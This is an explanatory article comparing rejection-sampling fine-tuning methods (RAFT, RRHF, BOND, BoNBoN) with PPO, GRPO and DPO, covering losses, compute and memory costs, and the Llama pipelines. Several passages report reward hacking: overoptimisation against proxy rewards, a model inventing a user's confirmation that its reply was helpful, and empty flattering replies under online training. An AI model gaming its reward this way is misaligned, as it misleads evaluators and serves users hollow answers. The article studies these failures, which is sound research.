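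Another experiment supports the objection. Dong and colleagues treated their 3-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained policies against two weaker proxies, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using both PPO and RAFT (this time with n = 16). With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising or levelled off.

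With the smallest proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both rewards, but its gold reward then dropped sharply as training continued. With the larger proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher and the later decline was much smaller. A better reward model reduced overoptimisation considerably, but replacing PPO with RAFT did not prevent it. The gold model is also a learned reward model and gets about a quarter of human comparisons wrong, so the test would not reveal errors that both the gold model and a proxy share.

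The gold reward usually began to fall when the proxy reward levelled off or rose more slowly. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early, which for RAFT means choosing the number of rounds as carefully as n.

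## What does RRHF add by ranking all the answers?

RRHF, short for "rank responses to align human feedback", fine-tunes a model on the best answer to each prompt, as RAFT does. It also penalises the model whenever it gives a worse answer a higher probability than a better one. In the 2023 experiments that introduced RRHF, most of its gain in reward disappeared without this penalty. RRHF roughly matched PPO on chat data in those experiments, but later tests have been less favourable.

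### The loss, with three answers

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, start with n answers to a prompt, which can come from the model itself, from another model or from people. A reward model gives each answer a score $r_i$. The model in training gives each answer a second score, the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{\log \pi(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}.$$

The ranking loss compares the two scores for every pair of answers, and the supervised loss covers only the answer with the highest reward, $y_{\text{best}}$. RRHF adds them without weights:

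$$L = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

Take three of the answers about the sky, with invented lengths and probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | Tokens | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 20 | −20 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | −8 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 15 | −18 | −1.2 |

The reward model ranks A above C and C above B, but B has the highest log probability per token. A and C are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing to the ranking loss. B is 0.2 above A and 0.4 above C, so the ranking loss is 0.6. The supervised loss on A is 20, or 1.0 if the training code averages over tokens, as it often does.

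The gradient of the ranking loss pushes B's score down twice as hard as it pushes A's and C's up, because B is in both misordered pairs. The supervised loss raises A's score further. RAFT would train only on A.

A pair stops contributing to the ranking loss as soon as its order is right, however small the gap. The summarisation method that inspired this loss also required a margin, which was larger for answers further apart in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because RRHF worked without it and tuning it would have taken time.

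Dividing by length matters because longer answers have lower total probabilities. Without the division, B would lead A by 12 instead of 0.2, mostly because B is shorter. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) tested this in a related method that uses the same per-token score. Removing the division lowered a Mistral 7B model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 21.5% to 11.9% and made its answers long and repetitive.

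### Why RRHF needs fewer models than PPO

PPO keeps four models in memory during training. RRHF can draw and score all the answers before training, so that only the policy has to be in memory while it trains. If RRHF scores the answers during training, it also needs the reward model.

RRHF has no value model because it compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. It also needs no reference policy if the answers are sampled from the model before training. At that point the model is still identical to the reference policy, so PPO's KL penalty would be zero for every answer.

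That argument applies only to scoring the answers. The loss doesn't limit how far the policy drifts during training, so RRHF relies on the fixed set of answers and a short training run (three passes in the main experiments) to limit this drift.

### The comparison with PPO

Yuan and colleagues used the Helpful and Harmless conversations, as the RAFT team did. They started from three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, Alpaca (a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions) and a version of Alpaca fine-tuned again on the dataset's preferred replies. For each prompt, RRHF ranked six answers, four from the starting model and two from the dataset. The same reward model ranked these answers, supplied PPO's reward and scored the test answers.

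The two main ways of drawing answers were diverse beam search, which looks for several probable answers that differ from one another, and top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random. The table gives the average reward on the test prompts.

| Method | Alpaca | Alpaca, fine-tuned again | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1.18 | −1.46 | −1.89 |
| PPO | −1.03 | −1.25 | −1.62 |
| RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 | −1.19 | −1.34 |
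| RRHF, top-p sampling | −0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Best-of-4 | −0.97 | not tested | not tested |

With Alpaca, RRHF and PPO are about equal. RRHF's −1.03 is the average of three runs, which scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. The top-p version leads PPO by 0.07, but by the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer its answers only 52% of the time. RRHF has a larger lead with LLaMA, but its answers were less fluent as measured by GPT-2's perplexity, which was 67 for RRHF and 43 for PPO.

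Human judges compared the Alpaca versions of RRHF (with diverse beam search) and PPO on 100 prompts. RRHF won 27 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 48. The two methods performed about equally in this test, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Excluding ties, the 95% interval for RRHF's win rate runs from about 38% to 66%.

Two details of the set-up may have favored RRHF in the comparison with PPO. RRHF trained on the dataset's replies as well as the model's own answers, and without those replies its reward was −1.08, slightly below PPO's. The team also took PPO's settings from a public configuration for a different model with 6 billion parameters, so tuning them might have improved PPO.

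### A "best-of-n learner"

The trained model's reward was usually close to the average reward of the best answer to each training prompt. Yuan and colleagues therefore call RRHF a best-of-n learner:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i\big].$$

| Answers ranked in training | Average reward | Average best reward | Trained model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from LLaMA, two from the dataset | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
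| Four from Alpaca, two from the dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Four from Alpaca | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Two from the dataset (Alpaca) | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first four rows, the trained model comes within 0.03 to 0.07 of the average best reward, so a single answer from it scores roughly as high as the best of several candidates. AlpacaFarm's expert iteration captured much less of the benefit of best-of-n, but people judged that test, while here the same reward model ranked the training answers and graded the result.

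RRHF's results depend largely on the quality of the candidate answers. Training Alpaca on only the dataset's two replies to each prompt lowered its reward from −1.18 to −1.31, because even the better reply usually scored lower than Alpaca's own answers.

For the second and third rounds, the newly trained model wrote new answers. Human judges slightly preferred the second-round model to the first-round one, with 10 wins, no losses and 90 ties. But by the third round, the gap between the test reward and the average best training reward had grown to 0.29. Some models had learned to add an invented exchange in which the user confirms that the reply was helpful and harmless. The team cut this text from the test answers but not from the training answers. When they left it in the test answers, the test rewards were again close to the average best training reward.

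### How much of the gain comes from ranking?

When Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking loss from a version of RRHF that used ordinary beam search, the reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca, the starting model, scored −1.18, so one round of training on the best answer alone gained only 0.04, and ranking added another 0.11. That 0.11 is larger than the 0.04 spread between the three repeated runs of the main experiment. This is evidence against training only on the best answer, although RAFT repeats its rounds and can choose from many more candidates.

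Ranking also makes the policy better at telling good answers from bad ones. The RRHF model gave the dataset's preferred reply a higher probability per token than the rejected one in 61.8% of pairs, compared with 45.1% for Alpaca and 46.0% for the PPO model. The reward model scored the preferred reply higher in 68.5% of pairs.

A newer experiment found that ranking contributed much less. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on long sums that it seldom solved. The model ranked its own solutions by comparing them in pairs. The researchers multiplied the ranking loss by an adjustable weight. With a weight of zero, the model trained only on the top-ranked solution.

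The best weight for the ranking loss, 0.01, raised single-attempt accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points over a weight of zero. Weights of 0.5 or more lowered accuracy, and the original RRHF uses 1. Removing the supervised loss reduced accuracy from 39.8% to 6.7%, below the untrained model's 10.6%. This is likely because a model can satisfy the ranking loss by making bad answers less probable, without making any good answer probable.

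The two experiments ranked and graded answers differently. Yuan and colleagues used one reward model for both, which favours a method that closely copies that model's ranking. Hiss and colleagues graded answers by correctness and ranked them with a weak judge, whose rankings agreed only slightly with those of a much larger model. They leave open whether a better judge would make the ranking loss more useful.

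A bad ranking can also do more harm when the model learns all of it. Hiss and colleagues trained the same model on school mathematics problems that it already solved every time, so only the judge's ranking separated the answers. The model's own rankings tended to conflict with those of a larger judge. Training on the model's rankings with RRHF lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 55.4%, while DPO, which used only the top and bottom answers, raised it to 69.3%. With the larger judge's rankings, RRHF raised accuracy to 70.3% and DPO to 75.5%. Hiss and colleagues suggest that DPO did better partly because its loss limits how far the model drifts from the reference policy.

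### Sampling during training

RRHF's robustness depends on sampling the answers before training. Yuan and colleagues tested an online version that updated the sampling policy every 32 training steps. Its reward quickly rose to 0.34, compared with −1.03 for the standard version, but GPT-2's perplexity on the answers rose from about 15 to 63.78. The model was producing friendly, empty replies that thanked the user and offered more help. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply that people would prefer these replies to the standard version's about 80% of the time.

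With fixed answers, the model can learn an exploit only if some of the stored answers already contain it. Online sampling removes this protection, because once the policy generates by chance a phrase that the reward model overrates, the next batch contains more of it.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 brought the reward to −0.86, higher than that of PPO or standard RRHF, and the perplexity to 19.76. But this fix removes much of the claimed simplicity, because it requires a reference policy, a reward model during training and a KL coefficient to tune. Online training also took about 30 hours, while standard RRHF took 4 to 6 hours to train and another 4 to 6 hours to sample its answers.

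Perplexity doesn't always reveal such a failure. In a test on film reviews, online RRHF without a KL penalty reached a reward of 0.99 out of 1, and its perplexity was slightly lower than the starting model's. Yet the model ended different reviews with the same sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." With the penalty, RRHF's reward was 0.635, about the same as PPO's 0.626.

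### Tests on newer models

In later tests on several newer models, RRHF has usually trailed the leading methods. The most direct retest against PPO is *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the same Helpful and Harmless data. A reward model not used in training scored RRHF at 0.523, the supervised starting model at 0.532, and PPO at 0.718. GPT-4 also compared each method's answers with the dataset's preferred replies on 100 prompts. RRHF won 28 comparisons and lost 39, while PPO won 57 and lost 22.

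PPO already scored 0.706 in that test before the researchers improved its settings, so careful tuning does not explain its lead. The result is evidence against the 2023 finding that RRHF matches PPO, though RRHF might have done better with different candidate answers, since it depends heavily on which answers it ranks.

Meng and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with RRHF and other methods. In the table, "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on public data, while "Instruct" models were the developers' own chat versions. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length.

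| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

RRHF improved every model but trailed DPO each time. *ConfPO* (2025) scored the same trained RRHF and DPO models with a different automatic judge. With that judge, RRHF was level with DPO on Mistral Instruct (36.0% against 36.1%) but still well behind on Llama 3 Instruct (35.4% against 43.8%). These tests gave RRHF only two answers per prompt, so they provide little evidence about the value of ranking a longer list. They also did not include PPO.

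Some papers still use RRHF as a baseline, such as *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), but broad comparisons no longer routinely include it. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) omits it from both a comparison of eight main algorithms and a separate test of 20 DPO variants on Qwen 2.5 models.

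## How much simpler and cheaper is rejection sampling than PPO?

PPO as usually run in 2023 needed more than twice as much memory as fine-tuning on selected answers and had more settings to tune. Methods without a value model have since closed most of the memory gap, and with a verifier they can close it completely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning still has the advantage of separating sampling from training, which lets developers inspect and reuse the answers. Choosing the best of n answers at the time of use is even simpler because it requires no training, but each response takes at least n times as much compute.

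### Models in memory

Training a large model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen model takes only the 2 bytes for the weight. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB during training and 14 GB when frozen. The table uses this size for every model and leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients.

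| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reference policy, reward model | 252 GB |
| PPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | policy, value model | none | 224 GB |
| GRPO | policy | reference policy, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | policy | none | 112 GB |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | policy | none | 112 GB |

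*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes 18 bytes per trained parameter and estimates that PPO needs 280 GB and supervised fine-tuning 126 GB, which is almost the same ratio. On 80 GB GPUs, PPO needs at least four to hold its models, while GRPO and fine-tuning need two. Rejection sampling also has to generate and score answers, but this step needs only 28 GB for two frozen models and can run before training starts.

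Many researchers could not afford full PPO. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on reducing PPO's memory use, omits experiments with full fine-tuning because of its "extreme cost". LoRA narrows the memory gap between PPO and fine-tuning by training only small corrections to frozen weights. The policy without its correction then serves as the reference policy, so PPO stores three 7-billion-parameter models (42 GB), while fine-tuning stores one (14 GB). The gap falls from 140 GB to 28 GB, plus the small corrections.

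The value model also takes time to train. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO in *Unlocking the Critic*, updating the value model took 151 of the 582 seconds in each step. A run of 300 steps used 388 GPU-hours, compared with 281 when the value model stayed frozen. The frozen value model also supplied the reward, since it had learned to predict whether an answer would be correct. This version matched ordinary PPO without using a verifier during the run. But the 281 hours exclude the earlier PPO run in which the value model learned from about 560,000 verified answers.

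### Settings, code and stored answers

PPO's settings include the KL coefficient, the clipping range, separate learning rates for the policy and the value model, the number of updates per batch and the reward scaling. According to the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), there have been many attempts to replace PPO with supervised methods because PPO's training is unstable, is sensitive to these settings and uses a lot of memory.

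Making only one update per batch is a simple way to reduce PPO's instability. When Li and colleagues made 2 to 16 updates per batch, the policy's choice of tokens became either almost deterministic or increasingly random. With one update, PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps. A single update also makes the clipping range mostly irrelevant.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has its own settings, with less guidance on how to choose them: n, the sampling temperature, the selection rule, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the number of rounds. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented in preference training, with no canonical implementation. According to Lambert, no developer has released clear details of the fine-tuning step.

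GRPO, by contrast, now comes ready-made in open-source libraries. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems using the GRPO trainer from one such library, TRL. The settings came almost unchanged from an earlier study of the same task. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry did 27 tuning runs, trying three learning rates and three training lengths on each of three prompt sets, and found that the best learning rate varied between sets. GRPO still scored higher. Chaudhry ran this search to rule out a weak baseline, so it doesn't mean that fine-tuning needs 27 runs. But the GRPO result does show that a developer can now get good results from reinforcement learning without a search, at least on a task with a published recipe.

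Rejection sampling separates sampling from training, which is harder to do with PPO or GRPO. The code that accompanies Lambert's textbook generates and scores the answers once, then reuses them for several training runs. Two runs train on the highest-scoring answers and two on random ones as controls. If the highest-scoring answers produce no better model than the random ones, the reward model is not providing useful information. The same check takes much more computation in reinforcement learning, because a new reward changes the policy, which must then generate new answers. Chaudhry's GRPO run with a random reward had to generate 19,200 answers.

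Stored answers also let developers remove bad examples before training, as the RAFT team did with stray emoji.

### The cost of generating answers

A common rule of thumb is that a model performs 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. If all models are the same size, we can add up the operations per parameter for each token that the policy generates:

- PPO needs about 20: 2 each for generation, the reward model, the reference policy and the value model, and 6 each for training the policy and the value model.
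- GRPO needs about 12, because it has no value model.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with n = 16 needs about 4.4: 2 for generation, 2 for scoring and 6 for training on one answer in 16.

Fine-tuning therefore takes the least compute per generated answer, but it uses more answers per prompt than PPO, which needs only one. With n = 16, each prompt takes 70 operations per parameter per token of answer length, 3.5 times as many as with PPO.

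These counts understate the time spent on generation, which produces one token at a time and uses a GPU inefficiently. Sessa and colleagues describe sampling as the main bottleneck when the policy generates answers during training. Every method has to generate answers, so skipping gradients on rejected ones saves a smaller share of the total time as answers get longer. RAFT's shorter training times came from an experiment that capped answers at 128 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues allowed 5,120.

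Fine-tuning can use more training computation than GRPO, as Chaudhry's budgets show. On each of two prompt sets with 100 problems, both methods sampled 19,200 answers. On the easy set, 13,834 of the answers sampled for fine-tuning were correct, and training on them for several passes took 47.2 million tokens, compared with 12.4 million for GRPO. On the mixed-difficulty set, fewer answers were correct, and fine-tuning took 15.9 million tokens, compared with 23.0 million for GRPO. Fine-tuning could sample all its answers in one batch job, while GRPO needed new ones at each of 300 steps.

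### When training pays for itself

Choosing among answers at the time of use avoids the cost of training but makes every answer more expensive. Let $C$ be the cost of training, $c$ the cost of generating one answer and $s$ the cost of scoring it. A trained model that answers once becomes cheaper than best-of-n after

$$M = \frac{C}{n(c+s) - c}$$

prompts. Bhatnagar uses this formula for the break-even point of 267,000 prompts in image generation. It depends heavily on the efficiency of training. A newer method reportedly needs only about 90 hours on a faster type of GPU instead of 2,000, which lowers the break-even point to about 36,000 prompts.

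For text, suppose that training takes 388 GPU-hours, as in the PPO run by Li and colleagues, that one answer takes one GPU-second and that scoring takes a tenth of that. The break-even points are then:

| n | Cost per prompt (GPU-seconds) | Break-even point (prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 411,000 |
| 16 | 17.6 | 84,000 |
| 64 | 70.4 | 20,000 |

If generation and scoring were ten times cheaper, the break-even points would be ten times higher. Failed runs and tuning also count towards $C$, so a developer who needs ten PPO runs to find good settings has to serve ten times as many prompts to break even. A service with a million prompts a day would pass every break-even point in the table on the first day, and would still do so within five days if only one of these changes applied.

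The formula assumes that the two options give equally good answers, which they did not in WebGPT or AlpacaFarm. It also assumes that the reward model stays the same. When developers improve the reward model, best-of-n can use the new version immediately, while a trained policy needs another training run. Best-of-n therefore suits experiments, services with few users, and questions that justify extra computation. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques.

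### Training one model to answer like the best of n

Several groups have tried to match best-of-n quality while generating only one answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers would achieve this with unlimited data, but Gui and colleagues found that it barely improved on the starting model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and drift from the starting model.

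An alternative is to make the best-of-n distribution the target of reinforcement learning. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is again the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score lower. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n) = (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log n.$$

Dividing by $n-1$ turns this into PPO's usual objective, with $\log F$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. For $n = 16$, $\beta$ is 0.067. The reward is −0.11 at the 90th percentile, −0.69 at the median and −2.30 at the 10th percentile, so the policy gains more by avoiding bad answers than by turning average ones into excellent ones.

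*Variational best-of-n* optimises this objective with PPO. Amini and colleagues estimate $F$ before training by sampling answers from the reference policy. Increasing n requires no more samples, because n is only a number in the objective. In one test, 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and worked almost as well as larger numbers. The training loop then took as long as ordinary PPO. The method therefore removes best-of-n's extra computation at serving time but keeps PPO's memory use and most of its settings.

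Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They then identified the trained models for which no other trained model had both a higher win rate and less drift. Half of these came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO and 4% from ordinary PPO. When they used average reward instead of win rate, PPO's share rose to 33% and variational best-of-n's stayed at 50%. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than all the trained models. On Reddit summaries, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones.

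*BOND*, the method of Sessa and colleagues, also uses the divergence in the opposite direction:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n).$$

Minimising the first term is the same as fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, which can spread probability too widely. The second term is the reinforcement learning objective, which can make the policy collapse onto a few answers. A summarisation model trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ and n = 8 came close to the best-of-8 distribution on both terms, while models trained on one term alone did well only on that term.

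The practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the policy towards the best of 2 answers from an *anchor*, a slowly updated average of the policy's weights. It draws only three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy trains on the better anchor answer, and the policy's answer gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is $-\tfrac14\log 16 = -\log 2$, which equals $\log F$ for the median.

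On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same drift than REINFORCE with any of four KL coefficients. Sessa and colleagues did not compare J-BOND with PPO in these tests. Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Developers still have to choose its settings, such as the speed of the anchor, and decide when to stop training.

*BoNBoN*, from Gui and colleagues, avoids reinforcement learning. It draws n answers to each prompt before training and keeps the best, $y_+$, and the worst, $y_-$. The loss is

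$$-\alpha \log \pi(y_+ \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi(y_- \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} - (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k\right)^{2}.$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer. The second sets a target for how much the odds of the best answer over the worst should increase. The target is the average increase under the exact best-of-n distribution, so it needs no tuning. For the four answers about the sky, it is $3 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13) = 5.5$ nats, so the odds of A over D should rise by a factor of about 245. Without the first term, the policy could meet the target by making both answers less likely, and in practice it tended to write very long answers.

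Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on dialogue and summaries, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It had a higher win rate than DPO and a related pairwise method at the same drift. The settings that let those methods match BoNBoN's win rate nearly doubled the length of their answers. The same reward model ranked the training answers and judged the results, and the comparison did not include PPO. BoNBoN did worse in the film-review test by Amini and colleagues, where it supplied only 4% of the best trade-offs on win rate and 7% on reward. The evidence is therefore stronger for BOND and variational best-of-n, both of which use policy gradients.

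### Why researchers choose best-of-n

Studies of human feedback often use best-of-n to compare reward models rather than to produce a model for users. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared rating each answer from 1 to 7 with choosing the better of two answers. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. They note that they could also have used PPO or a mixture of rejection sampling and PPO, but they chose rejection sampling for its "simplicity, and robust performance in comparison to other RL algorithms".

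Bansal and colleagues cite Nakano and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues and the RAFT paper for the claim about performance. Only Nakano and colleagues focus on choosing among answers at the time of use, as Bansal and colleagues did in their main experiment. The other two papers mainly test training on ranked or selected answers.

However, their experiment did not depend on best-of-n being better than PPO. They needed a procedure in which only the reward model differed, and best-of-n let both reward models rank candidates from the same unchanged policy. PPO would have made this harder because the two models' scores were on different scales, since one learned to predict ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1 and the other learned from pairs. The same KL coefficient would have restrained the two policies by different amounts, and tuning it separately for each policy could have favoured one of them.

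When people compared answers in pairs, a single Alpaca answer beat Davinci003's 33.9% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 Alpaca answers raised this to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on pairwise comparisons. But when people rated each answer separately, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model on the selected answers, so it was not specific to best-of-n sampling.

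Stiennon and colleagues had already used best-of-n this way in 2020, with up to 2,048 summaries per post. They described it as inefficient but simple, and valued the fact that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also mentions PPO's instability and slower optimisation, but gives more weight to separating the quality of the reward model from the effects of PPO. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) considers best-of-n performance a reliable measure for research on reward models.

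The proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* implies that that measure may not predict which reward model works best with PPO. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a similar difference in practice. Accuracy on the benchmark predicted best-of-n results well, but high accuracy was not enough for good results with PPO, which also depended on the training set-up. For PPO, the benchmark's developers therefore recommend using the top model's recipe to train a new reward model in one's own set-up, instead of just downloading the top model.

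## What does combining rejection sampling with PPO or other methods add?

Most pipelines that combine the methods use rejection sampling to build a fine-tuning set and then finish with PPO, GRPO or DPO. Fine-tuning on these answers gives the later stage a better starting point, corrects faults of style and passes skills from large models to smaller ones. Few developers have published runs that leave out a stage. In one such test from 2026, the combination worked best for a 27-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model did better with reinforcement learning alone.

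WebGPT combined the two methods only at inference, by applying rejection sampling to many answers from a PPO model, and this helped little. The pipelines below combine them during training.

### Llama 2

Meta used both methods for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. The team first collected 27,540 demonstrations and fine-tuned the pretrained models on them. It then gathered more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. As the data came in, the team trained five successive versions of the chat model. Annotators always compared answers from recent versions, which kept the reward models accurate as the chat model changed.

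Up to the fourth version, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, sampling from the most recent model and selecting with the best available reward model. After that, they ran PPO on the checkpoint produced by rejection sampling.

The Llama 2 team say that rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling is broader because it explores many answers to each prompt, whereas PPO generates one. PPO is deeper because each answer comes from a policy that already reflects the previous update. In Llama 2's PPO runs, which used batches of 512, the answers in the 300th batch came from a policy that had learned from the previous 299. In a round of rejection sampling, one unchanged model writes all the answers. The model is updated between rounds, so the difference in depth shrinks as developers run more of them.

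The team drew samples only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers. It ran PPO on models of every size, for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so that model's PPO run lasted roughly 18 to 37 hours.

The third version learned only from answers that the second had written, and it was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines in poems. A likely reason is that each round passes on only answers that the previous model wrote and the reward model scored highly, so a rarely used skill can fade. From then on, the team added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set. They report that this improved performance considerably and solved the problem, but they give no figures.

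The best sampling temperature also changed during training. For a model that had been through RLHF, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, above the more usual 0.7 to 1.0. This is probably because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied. The team recommends readjusting the temperature as training goes on.

### What PPO added to the fifth version

The Llama 2 team measured each version's win rate against ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. Meta's reward models judged one set of comparisons and GPT-4 judged the other. The team tested the fifth version with and without PPO, and it did better with PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest model beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons.

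PPO therefore seems to have improved a model that had already been through several rounds of rejection sampling. But the comparison did not include a model that received another round instead of PPO, so it cannot establish that PPO was the best use of the extra computation. It also did not include a model that went straight from supervised fine-tuning to PPO, so it is unclear whether the earlier rounds were necessary.

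Scores from Meta's reward models are biased here because PPO trained the policy to raise them. GPT-4 is a more neutral judge, but with 584 prompts, a helpfulness win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. The published human evaluation compared the finished models with other developers' models, so it doesn't show what PPO contributed.

### Rejection sampling followed by DPO

Meta replaced PPO with DPO in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, the team collected new human comparisons, trained a reward model and drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on the highest-scoring answers, along with synthetic data and a few human-written examples, and then ran DPO on the newest human comparisons. They tried PPO but found DPO needed less computation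 for large models and performed better, especially on following precise instructions. They published no scores for the PPO runs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The Llama 3 team also used rejection sampling to control style. In later rounds, they added instructions about tone and format to the sampling prompts. For code, these instructions led the model to add comments and use more informative variable names, which the fine-tuned model could then learn from the selected answers. The team also removed or edited answers with too many emoji or exclamation marks, and limited the share that contained apologies. In languages other than English, high temperatures sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer, so the team settled on a temperature of 0.6, half the best value for Llama 2.

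Strict filtering can hurt performance. At one point the Llama 3 team used an earlier Llama 3 model to grade coding answers for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. The team recovered the loss by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

Llama 3's DPO stage learned from human comparisons. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, use the sampled answers for DPO as well. Their fine-tuned model, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Of the 120 possible pairs, the algorithm keeps every pair for which

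$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the two scores in a pair must differ by more than 1.73. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer in such a pair at least 85% of the time. On 10,300 prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data, this rule kept 32,640 of about 1.2 million pairs.

Khaki and colleagues compared RS-DPO with PPO, with one round of fine-tuning on the best of the 16 answers, and with DPO on pairs chosen in other ways. They used two sets of prompts, one from Helpful and Harmless and one from WebGPT's published comparisons. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and compared their answers to 300 AlpacaEval questions with Davinci003's. The table gives the results with the stronger of two reward models.

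| Method | MT-Bench, Helpful and Harmless | AlpacaEval, Helpful and Harmless | MT-Bench, WebGPT | AlpacaEval, WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.23 | 71.0% |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2% | 5.11 | 69.8% |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | 5.26 | 65.3% | 5.14 | 65.6% |
| DPO, best and worst answers | 5.34 | 72.5% | not tested | not tested |
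| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.35 | 74.9% |

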